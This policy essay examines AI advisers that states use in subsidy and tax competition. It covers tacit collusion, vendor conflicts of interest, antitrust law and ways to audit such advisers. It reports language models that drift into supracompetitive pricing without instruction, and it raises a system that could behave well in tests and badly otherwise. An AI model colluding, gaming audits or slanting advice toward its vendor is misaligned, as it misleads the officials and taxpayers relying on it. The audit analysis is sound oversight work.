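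A similar vendor for governments could remove much of the secrecy that makes it hard for them to hold down subsidies. If one state planned to raise its offer from 10 to 11, the vendor would know before the firm did and could recommend a counteroffer to the other state early enough to make outbidding unprofitable. But the vendor could also use the data to help one state win by the smallest possible margin.

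The 12-month rule would be less effective for subsidies than for rents. Most apartment leases last a year, so older data are a poor guide to current rents. But when comparable plants are rare, a state's offer from a year ago could still be the best predictor of its next one.

Banning the use of confidential data also doesn't restrict advice based on public data. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the RealPage settlement a sham, telling Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Tax rates are public, so a shared adviser could help governments keep them high together without any confidential data.

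### What the vendor earns

A vendor's fees could give it a reason to favour restraint even if its clients care only about the current contest and have no retaliation to fear. When one state in the factory contest outbids the other, an adviser that works only for that state has no reason to count the other's loss. But suppose one vendor advises both states and charges each 1% of what it gains from a plant after paying the subsidy. The vendor earns $0.90 million if both offer $10 million but only $0.89 million if one of them offers $11 million, so it would prefer that neither raise its offer.

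States might even choose a common vendor for this reason, despite getting less accurate advice. In the theoretical model in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), consumers are worse off when firms' pricing algorithms are more closely correlated. Firms in the model also have more reason to give up accuracy for coordination when customers are more sensitive to price. That incentive could be strong for states competing for a firm that simply picks the highest subsidy, since such a firm is about as price-sensitive as a customer can be.

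The vendor's incentives change if it also works for the firm choosing a site. If the firm pays it 1% of the subsidy and both states make the same offer, the vendor's fees from both sides total $1 million whatever the size of the offer, so it has no reason to prefer low offers to high ones. If the firm pays 2%, the vendor earns $1.1 million when both states offer $10 million and $2 million when both offer $100 million, so it would profit from a bidding war between its own clients. It might also know the most each state would pay and the least the firm would accept.

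Nobody appears to have documented an AI vendor slanting its advice to a government in this way. The closest example involves access to a model rather than advice from one. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI let a few partners use GPT-4 before its release, which led to accusations of cronyism. At least one partner, the payments company Stripe, had received early investment from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

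A conflict of interest can also arise without any fee from the firm, because some companies that sell AI models, such as Amazon, also want tax breaks for their data centres. If a county used an Amazon model to decide how much to offer for an Amazon data centre, it would be taking advice from a model made by the company it was negotiating with. The county would have trouble telling whether the advice was biased unless someone independent had audited the model.

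## What oversight could detect a shift?

If a competition authority suspects that companies' software is keeping prices high, it can investigate the companies and sue them, as the US Justice Department did with RealPage. Two states that had both lowered their subsidy offers would be much harder to investigate, because competition law mostly doesn't apply to governments acting as governments.

### Why competition law mostly doesn't apply

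The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California scheme for marketing raisins, the Supreme Court refused to apply the Act to a state acting as a sovereign. The Court later explained in *Hallie v. Eau Claire* that this immunity rests on federalism and state sovereignty.

The immunity holds even when officials have poor motives. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a billboard company controlled more than 95% of the local market and was friendly with the mayor. The city restricted new billboards, which hurt the company's only serious rival, and a jury found that the city and the company had conspired. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the city was immune. It reasoned that officials agree with somebody when they pass a rule, so an exception for conspiracies would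 eliminate most of the immunity.

Two legislatures that kept their tax rates high to avoid competing would therefore probably be safe. Subsidies are slightly less certain, because the Court left open a possible exception for a state acting as a market participant. Setting a tax is clearly an act of government, but selling a firm cheap land looks more like something a business would do.

Cities have less protection from antitrust law than states do. A city is immune only if it is carrying out a state policy that allows it to restrict competition, and in *Community Communications Co. v. Boulder* the Supreme Court held that a general grant of self-government wasn't enough. Cities that agreed to cap their offers would need to point to a state law that at least made such a restriction foreseeable.

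### When states need permission from Congress

A separate rule, the Compact Clause of the US Constitution, forbids a state to make any agreement or compact with another state without the consent of Congress. Read literally, the clause would cover even the truce between Kansas and Missouri.

The Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). The case concerned a compact that 21 states had joined by 1972. The compact created a commission that could audit companies on a member state's behalf and recommend common tax rules. U.S. Steel and other companies argued that the compact was invalid because Congress had never approved it.

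The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that states need consent only if an agreement increases their power at the expense of the federal government. The Court accepted that acting together might give the states more bargaining power over companies, but this didn't mean they needed consent. Nor did the number of states that had joined or the formality of the agreement.

States that agreed to stop outbidding each other would therefore probably not need Congress's consent, since each could stop bidding on its own. The Court stressed that members of the tax compact could leave at any time, ignore the commission's rules and set their own tax rates. A compact that fixed a common rate, or let a commission block a member's bid, would lack some of those features and so be more likely to need consent.

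### Could parallel AI advice count as an agreement?

Suppose two states buy the same AI adviser, it tells both to offer $10 million for a plant, and both do. If they were companies, this alone would probably not break American law. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts now require an express agreement, and that the Supreme Court has called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that judges can't easily order a firm to ignore how its rivals are likely to react.

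Courts can infer an agreement from parallel behaviour if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions. Such evidence might be an email in which one governor's staff urge another's to buy the same AI adviser so that both can bid less.

The Compact Clause covers informal and even spoken agreements, but a state that follows a vendor's advice hasn't promised anything to another state. Even if a court called this an agreement, the 1978 test would probably allow it.

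The vendor may be more exposed to antitrust liability than its government clients. Among companies, it is illegal for a third party to coordinate rivals on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level, according to Hartline and colleagues. The Court in *Omni* protected private parties who lobby a government for anticompetitive rules, but a vendor that passed one state's planned offer to another would be selling a service rather than lobbying. It is unclear how a court would treat that vendor when its clients are immune.

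British law is more flexible about companies. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the ban on collusion applies to agreements and concerted practices between "undertakings". The term roughly means anyone engaged in economic activity, which normally excludes a government setting a tax. The CMA can also open a market investigation, which may allow it to remedy coordination without establishing whether businesses reached an understanding. This power would suit tacit collusion between AI advisers well, but no one has it over governments.

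European Union State aid control binds governments, but it limits overly generous offers and gives regulators no reason to look for suspiciously low ones. So noticing a shift would fall mostly to auditors, legislators, journalists and voters.

### Why similar offers prove little

Two states' offers might fall together because each fears a bidding war, because a recession has cut both budgets, or because both use an adviser that values plants less than officials did. Only the first would be tacit collusion. A rise is just as ambiguous, because it could come from advisers that recommend outbidding, a boom in tax revenue, or a shared overestimate of a plant's value.

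Researchers and regulators have four main ways to separate such explanations.

### Screening the offers

A statistical screen flags patterns that competition would rarely produce, such as offers that hardly vary or rivals that take turns winning. The CMA is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion, and it uses data analysis and AI to look for companies that rig bids for public contracts.

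To screen subsidy contests, an auditor would need every offer, including the losing ones, and enough detail to compare the plants. Suppose two equally matched states competed for six plants and won them in strict alternation. If a fair coin decided each contest, this would happen about 3% of the time.

But if an auditor screened all 1,225 possible pairs of American states this way, about 38 pairs would look suspicious by chance. States might also win in turn because a car plant suited one and a chip plant suited the other. A screen can therefore help an auditor choose which pairs to investigate, but it can't show why they took turns winning. And if comparable plants come up every four years, six contests take more than 20 years.

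An auditor who knew when each state adopted its adviser could compare the state's offers before and after adoption, as Assad and colleagues did with German petrol stations. But any change could come from more accurate valuations as easily as from restraint.

### Watching how a state reacts to a rival's surprise

Tacit collusion depends on retaliation, so an auditor can check how rivals respond when one state makes an unexpected move. The move needs a cause that doesn't affect the rivals directly, such as a court striking down part of the state's tax and forcing it to cut its rate.

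In the two-state tax game described earlier, a state that cares only about current revenue answers a four-point cut with a one-point cut. If it matched the full four points, then went back to its old rate once its rival did, that would look like retaliation. With subsidies, a higher counteroffer for the same plant is ordinary bidding, so an auditor would have to check whether the state also bid unusually high for the next plant.

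This test needs exact dates and a good account of why the rival moved. Imitation can look like retaliation, since voters may demand a tax cut because their neighbours got one. A legislature may also take so long to respond that other events could explain what it does. And if a truce holds, there is no retaliation to observe.

It would also miss an adviser that holds back out of habit, as some of Tran and Yu's language models seemed to.

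### Regret audits

Hartline and his co-authors propose a test that measures regret, which here means how much a player could have gained by choosing differently if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. The test doesn't require observing retaliation.

In the factory contest, suppose a state and its rival have both offered 10 for each of 20 plants. Offering 11 each time would have brought the state 89 per plant instead of 45, so its regret is 44 per plant and it fails the audit. If both had offered 100 each time, their regret would be zero and they would pass.

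How the auditor calculates regret matters. The simplest method compares a state's results with the best single offer it could have made in every contest. Colluding states can pass this test if they adjust their offers to information they share. Suppose half the plants are large and worth 200 to either state, while the other half are small and worth 40. Both states offer 100 for large plants and 10 for small ones:

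| Strategy | Large plant | Small plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state did: offer 100 or 10 | 50 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Best single offer: 101 every time | 99 | −61 | 19 |
| Offer 101 instead of 100, and 11 instead of 10 | 99 | 29 | 64 |

No single offer would have done better than what the state did, so the state has no regret by this measure. Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, which measures how much the player could have gained by replacing each of its choices with another one. The state's calibrated regret is 31.5, which the audit detects.

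*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler measure of regret is unreliable even when nobody has private information. One seller can steer certain learning algorithms into charging high prices in a large share of rounds, while both sellers still show almost no regret by that measure.

The audit needs a log of each price, the resulting sales and the algorithm's probability of choosing each price. The auditor uses this log to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version worked only if the algorithm gave every price some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the algorithm never tried. Governments don't choose subsidies at random, but if rivals' offers became available afterwards, an auditor could calculate directly what a different offer would have won.

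A player can cheat the audit by misreporting what it wants. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers with high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. A state could similarly understate a plant's value. If both states offered 10, a state that valued the plant at only 12 would gain nothing by offering 11. The audit therefore needs a valuation that officials wrote down before they bid, and someone to judge whether it was reasonable.

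This kind of audit also wouldn't work for most governments, because they compete too rarely. The result doesn't show why a state held back, so a state that did so because voters disliked the plant could fail unless the valuation included their objections.

### Testing the adviser in a simulator

An auditor who can't wait for enough real contests could test the adviser itself. Regulators' own staff can run such a test. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, had language models set prices for two firms in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the monopoly price was 8. Prices settled above the competitive level, although nobody had told the models to collude and they couldn't communicate. Results also differed between English and Portuguese, so an auditor should test an adviser in the language its officials use.

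An auditor of a government's AI adviser would need the same model version, the instructions officials gave it and the kind of data it saw. The auditor could then force a rival in a simulation to raise its offer for one round and see what the adviser recommends next. Running the same contest twice, first with instructions to win projects and then with instructions not to overpay, would show how much the wording mattered. In similar advice to businesses, the CMA warns that a traditional audit of an algorithm may not be enough and suggests stress-testing the wording of prompts.

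Real inputs may look different from those in any simulation. Hartline and colleagues point out that a system could also behave well during tests and badly otherwise, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions. They think reading the source code would help little, because a neural network's code reveals very little about its behaviour. A simulated truce would show that the adviser can hold back, but not whether officials had followed its advice.

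### If two states' offers fell by 30%

Suppose two states used to offer about $100 million for a certain kind of plant, and both now offer about $70 million. These records would help an auditor find out why:

| Record | Tacit collusion | Budget pressure | Better valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the plant, written before bidding | Still about $100 million | Still about $100 million | About $70 million |
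| Spending limit set before officials asked the adviser | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Adviser's reasons | The rival's likely reaction | Lack of money | Fewer jobs or less revenue than officials had assumed |
| Offers after a rival breaks ranks with a higher bid | Rise sharply in the next contest | Stay within the limit | Stay near $70 million |
| Offers after tax revenue recovers | Unchanged | Rise | Unchanged |

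When states collude, each also passes up an obvious gain. If the plant is still worth 100 to each state and both offer 70, each expects to gain 15, but offering 71 would bring 29. If each state now values the plant at only 70, offering 71 would lose money.

The explanations can also overlap. If both states lowered their estimates from $100 million to $85 million, better valuation would explain $15 million of the fall and leave the other $15 million unexplained. An auditor would then need the budget records before suspecting collusion.

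No single row is enough to detect a shift. An adviser's stated reasons may not be what drove its recommendation, and officials who wanted to hide a truce could write down a low valuation. An auditor could check the valuation against the jobs and revenue that similar plants actually produced. If both states use the same vendor, a software update could lower both estimates on the same day. Rerunning an old contest with the previous version of the model would help check for this.

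### What states actually publish

Few of these records are public, and even the cost of subsidies to the winning firms is often missing. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) reports that Good Jobs First found 14 states that don't disclose how much revenue they lose to data centre tax breaks. Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* describes an earlier study by the group, which found that only 11 of the 36 states with such subsidies name the companies that receive them.

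Indiana named the recipients but not the cost, while Virginia gives the cost but not the recipients. At most ten states both name the companies and report how much they lose. Even in those states, the names may not be very informative, because companies often use subsidiaries and code names.

*Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a Good Jobs First report (LeRoy and Tarczynska 2025), gives several reasons for the gaps. Some states never required any agency to collect the figures, and some have tax privacy laws that forbid publishing them. Iowa reports only every five years. Indiana's analysts said in 2024 that they could not publish a total without breaching confidentiality because too few companies had claimed the exemption.

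Indiana has since released a figure. The trade site AutoInformed reports that the state had lost $655 million by 2025 and that Amazon received more than 83% of that year's exemptions. According to a newer Good Jobs First study, 14 states still lack full annual figures. In some states the costs became public only because a legislator or journalist asked for them.

Changes in how published figures are calculated can also cause errors in a statistical screen. Virginia first reported that its data centre exemption cost $81 million in fiscal 2022, then revised the figure to $411 million after changing its method. A screen that didn't account for the revision could flag it as a fivefold escalation.

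### The accounting rule

American states and localities have a common rule for reporting tax breaks. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), a private body that sets their accounting standards, issued it in 2015 as Statement No. 77, *Tax Abatement Disclosures*. It defines a tax abatement as an agreement in which a government promises to give up tax revenue and a person or company promises to do something in return that benefits the government or its citizens. The person or company must make the promise before acting on it.

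Each year, a government has to report how much revenue it gave up in tax deals with companies, which taxes it reduced, who is eligible and whether it can recover the money if a company breaks its promise. It also has to describe anything else it committed to in those deals, such as building a road. A school district has to report revenue it lost because of a deal made by a city or state.

But a government can combine all the deals in a programme into one figure. It needn't name the companies, count the agreements, or say how long they last or what they will cost in future. GASB considered requiring all of these details. It decided that naming companies didn't serve the purposes of financial reporting, and that measuring future costs would need separate guidance. The rule doesn't cover grants or loans. It also excludes losing offers, because they never became agreements.

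An annual total of forgone tax is a very slow way to detect a change in bidding. Suppose a state signs one $100 million deal a year and spreads each tax break equally over ten years. With ten deals running at once, it reports $100 million a year. If its new offers fall by 30%, the next report shows $97 million, and the full fall takes ten years to appear. Good Jobs First has proposed that governments report agreements before they have given up any tax, which would reduce this delay.

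It is also unclear which data centre exemptions the rule covers. Good Jobs First argues that these exemptions qualify because the state gives up revenue in return for investment or jobs, and it accuses most of the silent states of breaking the rule. But the group itself summarises the statement as excluding ordinary sales tax exemptions on business inputs, and GASB excludes tax breaks that a company earns without first making a promise. An exemption that a state grants after a company commits to invest $200 million is easier to call an agreement than one that any buyer of servers can claim.

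Some governments that follow the rule still can't publish everything. Nearly a quarter of the 78 governments GASB interviewed had five or fewer agreements, so a total could reveal one company's tax bill. The rule lets governments omit information that the law forbids them to disclose, if they explain what is missing. The Washington Department of Revenue, for example, marks confidential entries with a "D".

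### Keeping better records

The most useful new record would be a log of the advice. Before each offer, officials would save their estimate of the plant's value, the instructions given to the adviser, the model version, its input data and its recommendation. Afterwards they would add the offer they made and explain any difference from the recommendation. An auditor could then rerun the advice and distinguish the adviser's influence from the officials' own choices.

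Storing such a log should cost little next to a $100 million subsidy. The larger problem is that the log would contain firms' confidential plans and the state's highest acceptable offer, and a leak during negotiations would be expensive. Officials might also ask sensitive questions through personal chatbot accounts, so the log would work only if the state required them to use the official system.

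A register of vendors would show which governments use each adviser, whether the vendor pools their data and how it earns its fees. A county could then find out that its adviser also works for the company it is negotiating with. But if the register were public, states could also see which rivals share their adviser, and a state that wanted less competition could choose the vendor its rivals use. Making only the information about data pooling and fees public, and giving client lists only to auditors, would reduce this risk.

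After a deal closes, Good Jobs First wants annual reports on each facility's tax break, jobs created, wages and real owner. LeRoy and Tarczynska would penalise companies that don't supply the figures. The group also wants states to publish what each local government loses, as Nevada does, according to the Tega Cay Sun. These reforms would mainly help voters judge past deals. Detecting collusion would also require states to publish losing offers.

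### Would publishing offers help rivals hold back?

Disclosure rules meant to expose a truce between states could make one easier to keep, because a state can punish a rival's higher offer only if it finds out about it. The CMA warns that sharing sensitive information can sustain collusion even without an explicit agreement.

Delaying the publication of offers would weaken the truce, but only if governments are impatient. In the earlier example with a comparable plant every four years, keeping offers secret until after the next contest would probably break a truce between governing parties. If plants come up every year and the discount factor is 0.95, offers would have to stay secret for 14 years to break it.

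A four-year delay would also keep the cost of a deal from voters until after the next election. Staggered disclosure could avoid part of this problem. Auditors would see all the offers immediately, and the public would see the winning package once the deal closed and the losing offers later. But publishing the winning package when the deal closes would give rivals the information they need to know that someone broke the truce.

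For large subsidies, prompt publication still seems worth the risk. These contests are rare and the rivals keep changing, so a truce is unlikely even if offers are public. Publication would also let states check what firms and consultants had told them about rival offers, and be more sceptical next time. If a bluff makes a state pay $60 million when $40 million would have been enough, the public loses $20 million without any collusion. Delaying publication makes more sense when a few neighbours often compete for similar offices or warehouses.

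States could share an auditor without giving each other their records. The commission in the *U.S. Steel* case audited companies for its member states and could disclose its findings only as the laws of the state requesting the audit allowed. A similar body could examine AI advisers, but it would need strict limits on what it told its members, or they could coordinate through it.

### Do enforced rules work on AI agents?

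There is little direct evidence on what oversight could detect a shift toward collusion or a race to the bottom. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) leaves to future research whether rules for groups of AI agents have the effects their designers want. It suggests varying the rules and how often a platform audits its agents. Researchers could do the same with simulated states.

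The climate game described earlier suggests that the size of a penalty matters. But its penalties enforced cooperation, so it is only weak evidence of how well penalties would prevent collusion.

An instruction without a penalty can also have a large effect, but not always the intended one. The CMA suggests that businesses consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints to pricing systems that use language models. But in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini overreacted to a simple instruction of this kind.

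For companies, the CMA combines such advice with legal penalties. It can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover, and it offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. It has also extended leniency to companies that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. A state could copy some of this by protecting and rewarding employees who report that a vendor is passing on the state's offers.

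Other approaches restrict the algorithm directly. San Francisco has banned algorithms from setting rents. Hartline and colleagues criticise the ban because it also excludes algorithms that increase competition. They describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a monitoring program to each pricing algorithm, so that the two together show no regret.

Governments should be careful about copying that last rule. In the factory contest, it would forbid mutual offers of 10 and allow mutual offers of 100. That kind of competition among sellers benefits customers, but a legislature that imposed the rule on state AI advisers would require them to recommend a bidding war.
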